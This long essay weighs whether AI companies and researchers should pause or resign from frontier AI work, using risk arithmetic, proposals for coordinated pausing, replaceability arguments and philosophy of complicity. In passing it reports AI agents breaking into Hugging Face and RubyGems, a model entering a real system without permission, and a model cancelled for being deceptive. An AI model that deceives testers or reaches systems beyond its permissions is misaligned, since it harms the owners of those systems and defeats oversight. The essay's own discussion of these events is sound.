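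Commentators also disagree about how much risk a company may accept on other people's behalf. The security researcher Sean Heelan complains that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must continue and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should not train unless it can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. thezvi would tolerate some incidents if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage could be unlimited. thezvi's position better fits the criteria for stopping research. Requiring a guarantee against every intrusion would forbid some research whose failures people can repair and pay for, but compensation is useless if a disaster leaves nobody alive to receive it.

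Anthropic's condition for stopping is vaguer. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong.

### The argument from competition

The usual defence of continuing is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one will take the lead. Customers, investors and the best researchers would move to whoever has the strongest model, and the careful company would lose its influence over how people build the most dangerous systems. In an open letter in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. The full text is in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee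 Open Letter*.

Company rules can add to this pressure. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of being the first to build a very powerful system, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first. Its careless rival has the other 40%, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is

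0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 18%

If the careful company stops permanently, the rival is certain to be first and the risk rises to 30%, so s in the break-even formula is negative.

The result is different for a short delay that reduces the careful company's own risk from 10% to 8% and its chance of being first from 60% to 55%. If the rival's risk is 30%, the total barely changes, falling from 18% to 17.9%. If the rival's risk is only 12%, the total falls from 10.8% to 9.8%, so the delay is worthwhile. If a rival with a 30% risk responds by delaying too, so that the careful company's chance of being first stays at 60% and the rival's risk falls to 25%, the total is 14.8%. The argument is therefore much stronger against stopping for good than against slowing down, and it applies only if the careful company is much safer than its rivals.

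thezvi doubts that it is. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to adopt good practices and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them. Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then usually become more interested in it. thezvi accepts that this works but thinks that even the best current practice is woefully inadequate. A company can also set an example from second place, so it doesn't need the lead for this.

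A company that is ahead can wait, at least for a while, without falling behind. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless another company caught up. But leads are short, and Amodei considers six weeks a substantial amount of time because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

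The argument that a slowdown would let rivals catch up may be weaker internationally than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and read published research. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This analysis assumes that the whole American industry slows down; a company that slowed down alone would still lose ground to its American competitors.

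Lifland accepts that China matters but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. It is hard to know whether a pause would persuade China, but if it failed, the United States might lose only part of its lead.

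Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of competition and partly because of the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. His answer would show whether the disagreement is about how to get others to join, or whether he would oppose a pause even if rivals and China agreed to it.

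### Stopping together

If the objection to stopping is that others won't, companies could agree to stop together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. Whenever a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
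4. Researchers analyse the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor who tests all their models, or a law. The third step matters most because it removes the advantage that rivals would otherwise gain from one company's honesty about its tests. In August 2026 OpenAI carried out something like the first two steps with Astra, and Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Anthropic did slow down three months later, though nobody has shown that OpenAI's example influenced the decision.

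Amodei had called for coordination in September, in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried by AI's growing part in building its successors and by the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Starting with evaluators makes sense, because a company won't hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier.

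In his second essay, Amodei turned to law, arguing that companies should assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it, not only when they release it, and that the authorities should be able to block training or internal use if safety lags behind capability. In a September policy statement, OpenAI cites a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, and supports voluntary industry standards and compatible international rules for deciding when development should slow or stop. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

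A proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would redirect work rather than stop it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds at which automated AI research becomes seriously risky. Companies that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues want any such policy to avoid penalising the more cautious companies and countries, though they aren't certain that pacing the research would do more good than harm.

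Coordination also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

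American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but generally leaves a company free to slow down by itself. Stopping alone is therefore legally safer than agreeing to stop together, but the argument from competition is that a careful company that stopped alone would fall too far behind its rivals. The law also discourages companies from saying openly that they will pause if others do. thezvi, who wanted Anthropic to hold back its next models, advised it not to announce or promise anything.

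thezvi thinks companies avoid the problem if they slow down in response to a law or a lawsuit. Florida's attorney general offered OpenAI such a chance around the time of the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation, by asking a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. The order would have bound OpenAI and left its rivals free to continue. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

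## What changes when one researcher stops

Someone who works at an AI company faces a smaller version of the argument from competition. Suppose Jonas leaves the bookkeeping project because he thinks nobody should build such agents. The company advertises his job, and within a few months somebody else is building them. The replaceability argument concludes that his leaving changed nothing. It has three premises:

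1. If a researcher stops, someone else will do the work.
2. The replacement will do it no more safely.
3. A choice matters only for the difference it makes to what happens.

Some reasons to stop, such as not wanting to be complicit, don't depend on making a difference. But even people who care only about effects have good reason to question the argument that one researcher's stopping makes no difference.

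Many people at AI companies believe that someone worse would replace a researcher who stops. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

When one researcher resigns, the company carries on and keeps its place in the race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes a trap in which stopping gives the lead to whoever worries least. That may be true when a whole company stops, but a researcher can accept this argument and still leave.

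### A laboratory of 1,000 researchers

If one of a laboratory's 1,000 equally productive researchers leaves and the job stays empty for three months, output falls by 0.1% during that time. If the laboratory then hires someone 90% as productive, output stays 0.01% lower than it would have been. Over a three-year project, the laboratory loses 3 researcher-months while the job is empty and another 3.3 in the remaining 33 months. Its staff can do 6.3 researcher-months of work in about four and a half hours, so the project finishes that much later.

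The example is misleading if some researchers have scarce skills. If only five people can work out why a huge training run is failing, and losing one delays the run by six weeks, that delay is about 220 times as long as the one in the example.

An estimate based on one departure is misleading if others follow. Suppose a respected team leader resigns, 19 colleagues follow, and the laboratory needs a year to replace them with people 70% as productive. Output then falls by 2% for a year and by 0.6% afterwards, which delays the project by about 12 days.

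The effect on the whole field depends on where the replacement comes from. If a physicist moves into AI to take the job, the total amount of AI research stays almost the same. Hiring from a rival leaves a gap that the rival then has to fill, and hiring from a safety nonprofit reduces the safety work done there. AI systems may also take over part of the departing researcher's work, since they already do a growing share of the research.

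For safety researchers, by contrast, the effect on output is a reason to stay. If 50 of the 1,000 work on safety, losing one of them cuts safety work by 2% for three months and by 0.2% afterwards, while the rest of the laboratory continues at full speed. Because they can be replaced, they have less reason to worry about leaving, and the case for staying depends on the replacement being worse.

### Whether tiny contributions count

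Jonathan Glover (1975) argues in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that an effect often seems too small to matter only because we compare it with a much larger problem. Saving one person seems pointless beside a famine, though anyone would think it important in another setting. Four and a half hours may seem too short to matter for the same reason.

Suppose each extra year of preparation cuts the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. A delay of four and a half hours would then cut the risk by about 1 in 190,000, which for 8 billion people is an expected saving of 42,000 lives. But a delay can also lead to deaths. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, so a system that ended ordinary deaths would save about 33,000 people in the same few hours. Both estimates assume that this laboratory would otherwise have been the first to build the system. Even a short delay can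 therefore have a large expected effect, but whether that effect counts for or against leaving depends on the same disputed numbers as before.

Glover also considers harms spread so thinly that nobody notices one person's contribution. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that we should count each contribution as a fraction of the total harm instead of rounding it down to zero, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

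Parfit (1984) describes a grimmer version in *Reasons and Persons*, with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit thinks the torturers plainly act wrongly, and that we should judge such acts by their combined effect.

Some harms happen all at once when a total passes a threshold, so most contributions make no difference. Kagan (2011) argues that an act can still be wrong because of its expected results, even when what any one person does seems irrelevant. Suppose a treaty will prevent a disaster if it takes effect before the laboratory finishes, and the decisive moment is equally likely to fall at any time in a particular year. A delay of four and a half hours then has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of preventing the disaster, which is worth a lot even though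 the delay will almost certainly achieve nothing.

These arguments show that a small difference counts, but not that stopping makes a difference. If a 101st bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home, the villagers lose their lunch anyway. If the substitute is slower and takes only 90 beans, staying at home saves 10. To answer the replaceability argument itself, we have to consider what stopping changes besides the work that gets done.

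### The other effects of leaving

Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country shouldn't do this research but says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise do it. Glover notes that a hired killer could use the same excuse, but finds it surprisingly hard to refute if only consequences matter.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, because the answer depends on how "that" is described. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on weapons, but nothing would change if scientists took only the weapons jobs that equally qualified people would otherwise take. We could ignore what others will actually do, but then following the test can lead to disaster, such as one country disarming alone and being destroyed.

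Glover has more success with side effects, the first of which is **the work done instead**. Other applicants probably don't choose projects for their social value, so a scientist who turns down the weapons job and looks for something useful may add work that nobody else would have done. The same caution about replacements applies here, because someone else may have wanted the useful job.

Leaving also sends a public signal. A rejected applicant for the weapons job will only complain about the job market, whereas someone who refuses it on principle makes the work a little less respectable. The person who refuses can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover adds that these effects can spiral, as when a party that loses votes looks like a loser and then loses more. One resignation could similarly make the next one easier. But he concedes that fame matters,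 since a refusal by Bertrand Russell might have changed a lot, while most people attract little notice.

However, the company loses a cautious researcher who might have objected to a risky plan before outsiders heard of it. This loss matters only if managers listen to such objections. The chance to object is also a poor reason to stay and secretly work slowly. Glover warns that a scientist who does this has to lie constantly and may find it hard not to lie outside work too.

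Finally, departures change who remains. Suppose 200 of the laboratory's 1,000 researchers would object to a dangerous training run. If 100 of them leave, and only one in ten of their replacements would object, the number of objectors falls to 110. If managers would cancel the run only after at least 150 objections, they would have cancelled it before the departures but now go ahead. One resignation barely changes the number of objectors, but a call for all safety-minded staff to leave could reduce it a great deal.

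### Two resignations from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He was leaving the industry.

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* includes much of Coxon's statement. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't understood what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to build superintelligence themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon was fairly optimistic about agreements between American companies, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

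His post had more than 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares that figure with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar warning, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

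Coxon can reasonably be credited with starting that week's debate, but it is much harder to say how much his resignation added to it. Public opinion had already turned against data centres, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) lists two more disclosures from the same week: Anthropic reported a fourth case of a model getting into a real system without permission, and researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems in May. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

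Leaving probably made him more believable. He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a high valuation of Anthropic, because he had left after four months and his shares would have vested only after six. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial stake in the industry.

There is no sign that Coxon's absence slowed Anthropic's research. The company postponed its next pretraining run that autumn, and pretraining was Coxon's field, but Amodei did not link the delay to any particular incident. Coxon may have influenced the decision by adding to public pressure, but nobody has shown that he did.

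Other people also spoke out or left. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they had kept private once they see others doing so. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, was one of those who left. But his main complaint was about OpenAI's safety culture, and he was less worried about human extinction, so he may well have left anyway.

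Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon's announcement, so Coxon's resignation can't explain his, though Benton says it led him to publish his reasons sooner. Unlike Coxon, he was moving to a related job, at the evaluator METR. He thinks a company could lose control of its systems, or set off an intelligence explosion, without the public knowing, and he doubts that politicians will restrain what they can't see. He wants companies to report incidents and near misses, disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and submit to independent assessment. He would consider even holding AI progress at its present pace a win.

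Benton's move is a good example of the work a researcher can do instead, because his knowledge of a frontier company is useful to an evaluator. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that outside evaluators such as METR shape public discussion of AI risk, add people to work that companies also do, and may gain more power later. However, they depend on companies for access. METR got access to Anthropic's internal data that autumn, but there is no evidence that Benton's arrival caused this.

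### Bengio's letter and the case for staying

On 8 October, the newsletter Transformer published an open letter from Yoshua Bengio to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio (2026) urged those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes gave way to making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claims that America must reach recursive self-improvement before China and that each company must get there before its less scrupulous rivals. He added in a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that even safety staff contribute to the danger in some ways.

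Bengio wrote that he wasn't judging those who stay, and conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He asked those staying to reflect honestly, because he hadn't done so himself. For years he had played down colleagues' warnings, since he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

The replaceability argument is convenient for anyone who likes the job, and that is a serious worry about it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, explains that Glover had a similar worry. He feared that people who accept harmful acts when they "make no difference" would use the idea to excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour. But convenience doesn't make an argument false, and Bengio has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI,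 and told his readers that it needed people like them.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had already replied briefly and publicly to Coxon. He agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that he considered the risk from present models low. His reply explains how someone can stay without denying the danger, but not why staying is better.

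The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, gives a much fuller defence in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He agrees with much of what Bengio would later write. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will build it anyway.

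Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous behaviour in frontier models, share the results and support regulation. The industry looks worse to him without it. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. This matters because some of them might be working for Bengio or METR.

Carlsmith also argues that his choice doesn't depend on whether the company is good overall. An employee usually strengthens whatever an organisation is doing, so working for a harmful one is usually harmful, but a particular job can reduce the harm. He argues that even a pause would need safety research to make use of the time, and that some of that research is easier to do inside the company. A commenter replied that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of campaigning for an international treaty, where his skills might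 do more good.

Bengio and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how much insiders can change, and the events of 2026 partly support both. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model was deceptive, so internal safety work can stop a release. But if one of the researchers had left, a replacement would probably have found the same results. In June, staff at the same company had traced an alert to the right test and advised that the test could continue.

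Some people stay to raise the alarm later, when the danger is clearer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is unlikely to work for most of them. Companies are likely to keep crucial information among senior researchers and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. An insider may also get only one chance to raise the alarm, and needs clear evidence.

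Bengio's letter was addressed to many people at once, which matters because a company can replace one safety researcher in three months but couldn't easily replace fifty who left together. If only half of them leave, the company may be left with a smaller and more compliant team. A researcher might therefore agree to leave only if enough colleagues do the same. Carlsmith considers a related argument that each company should act as it wants all companies to act. He replies that this fails when some competitors will race whatever the others do. That objection is weaker for fifty colleagues who can talk to each other and agree on a date to leave.

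### Leaving, staying and speaking out

A researcher can also stay and publicly recommend a halt. The closest example in 2026 with many participants was the July open letter on pacing AI development, which 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed by September (Financial Express, 2026). They asked only for the option to slow down, and signing was fairly safe because several of Anthropic's founders had signed too. Hubinger's statement was more personal and more alarming, but he didn't call for a halt either.

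An invented example shows when each choice is best. A safety researcher's work inside a company reduces risk by 10 units, some of which a replacement would achieve. Her influence on decisions reduces it by another 2. If she leaves for an outside evaluator, she reduces risk by 4 units more than the evaluator's next-best applicant would have. A public call for a halt reduces risk by 2 units whether she makes it from inside or as she leaves, but making it from inside halves her influence.

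| | Replacement achieves 9 of the 10 units | Replacement achieves 6 | Replacement achieves 6, a public call is worth 1, and making it from inside costs all her influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave and call for a halt | 4 + 2 = **6** | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Stay quietly | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = **6** |
| Stay and call for a halt | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 1 + 2 = **7** | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 |

Leaving has the best expected effect when a researcher is easy to replace in safety work, has little say in decisions, and can do something useful elsewhere. The case is stronger for people who make models more capable, because even a slightly slower replacement reduces the danger. Coxon, a newcomer working on pretraining, fits this description fairly well, although nobody could have counted on 100 million views. Someone deciding whether to resign should plan for an audience closer to Sharma's, or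 much smaller, because the comparison leaves out resignations that nobody noticed.

Staying and keeping quiet is best when the work needs access to frontier models, the likely replacement would be clearly worse, and speaking out would destroy influence that is doing good. A researcher who claims such influence should be able to name a decision that went differently because of it.

Staying while recommending a halt is best when the employer tolerates it and the researcher's position makes people listen. Speaking up also corrects the false impression, which silence can create, that the people closest to the technology are comfortable with the race. If the company fires the researcher for recommending a halt, the dismissal may bring the message to more people than the statement did.

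A researcher who stays can usually leave later, while one who resigns may not be able to return. That favours staying for a while when the choice is close, if the work does little harm in the meantime. But vesting shares and new friendships can make leaving harder, and Bengio's experience suggests that people become worse at judging their own work. Carlsmith tried to guard against this before he started. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and wrote that losing the freedom to say what he thinks in public would be a strong reason to go.

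## Reasons to stop that do not depend on changing the outcome

Some people would refuse dangerous work even if they were certain that a replacement would do it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a person in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

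### What Williams concludes

Utilitarians judge an act by how much wellbeing it produces, so they would tell George to take the job and think the answer obvious. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that he means wholeness more than honesty. A person's actions are their own when they come from convictions the person takes seriously. If George has to set his convictions aside whenever a rival's plans change which choice produces more wellbeing, the rival is in effect deciding what George does with his life.

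Williams's complaint is about which considerations George may use to reach an answer. He doesn't claim that the story proves George should refuse, though readers often take it that way. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a traveller named Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that the utilitarians are right that Jim should shoot. He doesn't hold that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, and he doesn't want anyone to add integrity to the calculation as one more benefit.

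A rough calculation still helps explain why the two cases feel so different. Suppose George's research would lead to 100 deaths and his rival's to 120, and that George gives a death he helps cause w times the weight of a death he fails to prevent. He should refuse if 100w is greater than 120, or w is above 1.2. Jim should refuse only if w is above 20. Someone with a w of 2 would therefore turn down George's job but shoot the captive in Jim's case. Williams would have disliked this calculation because it treats George's convictions as one more quantity to weigh, but it shows that people can take special responsibility seriously without ignoring consequences.

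Schummer (2018) concludes in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* that such research is wrong on both utilitarian and duty-based grounds. But a utilitarian could agree that nobody should do the research and still prefer that George take the job rather than his rival.

### The charge of keeping clean hands

Consequentialists reply that twenty more people die so that George can keep his hands clean. Glover called this attitude being possessive about one's own virtue.

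Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, answers that the charge of self-indulgence is about motive. It fits someone who cares less about other people than about being a caring person. A utilitarian can be guilty of this too, if he abandons someone who depends on him in order to serve the general good and enjoys the thought of his own impartiality. Someone who says "not through me" could have any of several motives. He may be afraid of being tainted, or too proud to let others dictate to him, or he may simply hate what poison gas does to people. Williams admits that it isn't easy to tell which motive is at work, even in oneself. A refusal that badly hurts the person who makes it is some evidence against vanity. George's would hurt him badly, though it would also hurt his children.

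This clears George of self-indulgence, but consequentialists can still object that his refusal does nothing for the twenty extra victims. He needs a reason to think that taking part in a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, and his feelings about it aren't enough.

### Complicity

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz offers such a reason in *Complicity* (2000). He begins by observing that groups and institutions produce most of the serious harms of modern life, and that individual members rarely make a difference to them. If people were responsible only for the effects of their own actions, nobody would be responsible for these harms.

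Kutz therefore proposes that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in the wrong or the harm, regardless of how much difference they make. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains this with Kutz's main example, the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew took part, and thousands more people planned and supported the raid. The firestorm would have killed just as many civilians if one bomber had stayed at home. Levine doesn't think anyone should accuse an individual airman of homicide, but he thinks every airman has a connection to those deaths that a person at home in Iowa lacks. They owe regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. Anyone who also causes harm directly has more to answer for.

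The principle depends on intention, so a small contribution can matter more than a large one. In another of Kutz's examples, a driver knowingly takes part in a robbery, though he doesn't know that the target is a bank. A gun dealer sells the robbers a shotgun without checking the buyer's record. The dealer's carelessness may have done more to make the robbery possible, but only the driver intended to take part in a robbery.

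AI research differs from both examples because the worst harm hasn't happened. A researcher can apply Kutz's principle in advance by asking what she would have to answer for if it did. She can also ask whether imposing the risk is already wrong, as Coxon suggested when he resigned from Anthropic. Three employees of the same company would get different answers to these questions.

Suppose a researcher trains frontier models for a company. She knows what the company is building, contributes to it, and intends it to succeed. If building it is wrong, she is complicit, even though the company could quickly replace her.

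The second researcher studies how the models fail. If her job is to fix whatever is holding up the next release, she is contributing to the same project as the first researcher, even if she thinks of it as safety work. She is doing something different, though for the same employer, if her job is to find out whether the company should stop and she can report that it should. Most jobs probably mix the two. To judge her own, she could look at what happened the last time her results were inconvenient.

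The payroll administrator is the hardest case. He knows what the company does, and without him the researchers would soon stop coming to work. Levine includes ground staff among those morally connected to the bombing of Dresden, which suggests that the administrator is a participant too. But he can honestly say that he only intends to pay people on time, and he would do the same job at a bakery. He seems to have some reason to reconsider his role, and the first researcher seems to have much more. Kutz's principle alone doesn't determine how much more, or at what point someone has to resign.

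The Oxford legal philosopher Gardner, who debated the subject with Kutz in 2005, argued that accomplices must make a difference, and that they do so by influencing what the main wrongdoer does. If so, it could matter again whether someone else would have taken the accomplice's place, unless supplying something counts as making a difference even when others were ready to supply it.

### Norbert Wiener's refusal

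Norbert Wiener, a mathematician whose wartime work helped found the theory of automatic control, refused to help with missiles while admitting that his refusal would not stop anything. A research scientist at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. The Atlantic Monthly published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

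The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed Wiener that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He also thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. Since he didn't want to take part in bombing defenceless people, he had to consider whom he gave his ideas to.

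Wiener hoped his refusal would have some effect, but it didn't depend on that. He pointed out that the company could get the paper from the government anyway, so he could "only protest pro forma". He was still glad of the chance to raise the issue in public, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make up their own minds. He also said that he didn't expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

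The socialist writer Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought his critics had lower moral standards but better logic. People who refuse to take part in a project can also be mistaken about what it is. Wiener was wrong about missiles, for example, since some now shoot down other missiles.

A year later, in *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), Wiener was less sure that holding back made sense. He wrote that scientists could not suppress the new field of automatic control, and that trying would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He recommended explaining the work to the public and keeping one's own research as far from war as possible. His point about irresponsible engineers is close to the older chemist's argument to George, but Wiener didn't conclude that he should do military work himself.

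### Joseph Rotblat's departure

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at Los Alamos in early 1944. He had persuaded himself that the only way to stop Germany from using such a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He adds, in a passage reproduced in Miller (2005), that he never imagined the Allies would use their bomb, even against Germany.

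In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat describes how this reason stopped applying. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that this aim betrayed an ally. But according to The New York Review of Books, the remark wasn't what finally made him leave.

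Rotblat already doubted that Germany could build a bomb. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalls seeing how much effort the Americans needed, with all their resources intact, and realising that Germany would be defeated before it could build one. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, as he says in a longer extract in *Joseph Rotblat*. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

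Unlike Wiener, Rotblat couldn't protest, because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. They had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying for the Soviets, and they imposed the ban even though he showed that much of it was invented. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* that the true story apparently became public only with Rotblat's essay 40 years later, and he thinks it is more complicated than the usual version. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

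Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason and stayed after it no longer applied. Most often, they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists at least had a social conscience, but that they were a minority and most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

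Wiener objected to taking part at all. Rotblat had accepted the work as an exception justified by one danger, and he lost that justification when the danger ended. AI researchers who joined a company because a less careful rival might otherwise develop advanced AI first are in Rotblat's position, and they could decide now what news would end their own justification. Even Rotblat wasn't sure he had learned this lesson, and he wrote in 1985 that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

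### Duties that favour staying

Leaving doesn't undo what a researcher has already contributed. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* considers a designer who makes a weapon to defend her country against an aggressor. The design outlasts the emergency, and others can use it for unjustified harm. Similarly, suppose Jonas wrote the part of the bookkeeping agent that changes due dates, and nobody else fully understands it. If he leaves on Friday and the agent starts rewriting invoices on Monday, the firms that trusted it have a fair complaint against him, because he helped expose them to the fault.

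Colleagues may also have a complaint. Glover thought that someone who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others because they have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote leaves nobody with extra work. The Pomona College notes object that not doing one's part can be unfair even if nobody else is worse off. On either view, the complaint holds only if the shared task is worth doing. One of Glover's bandits who stays at home leaves the others with more to steal but doesn't wrong them. The colleagues with a real claim on Jonas are the ones who answer alerts at night, because they are protecting customers and there will now be four of them instead of five.

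These duties mostly affect how and when someone should leave. Jonas could give three months' notice, write down how his code works and answer calls afterwards. If the company let him, he could also stay only to make repairs and refuse to work on new versions. The duties can't justify staying indefinitely to build more of what he thinks nobody should build, since every new version would give him more to repair.

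### When leaving makes the harm more likely

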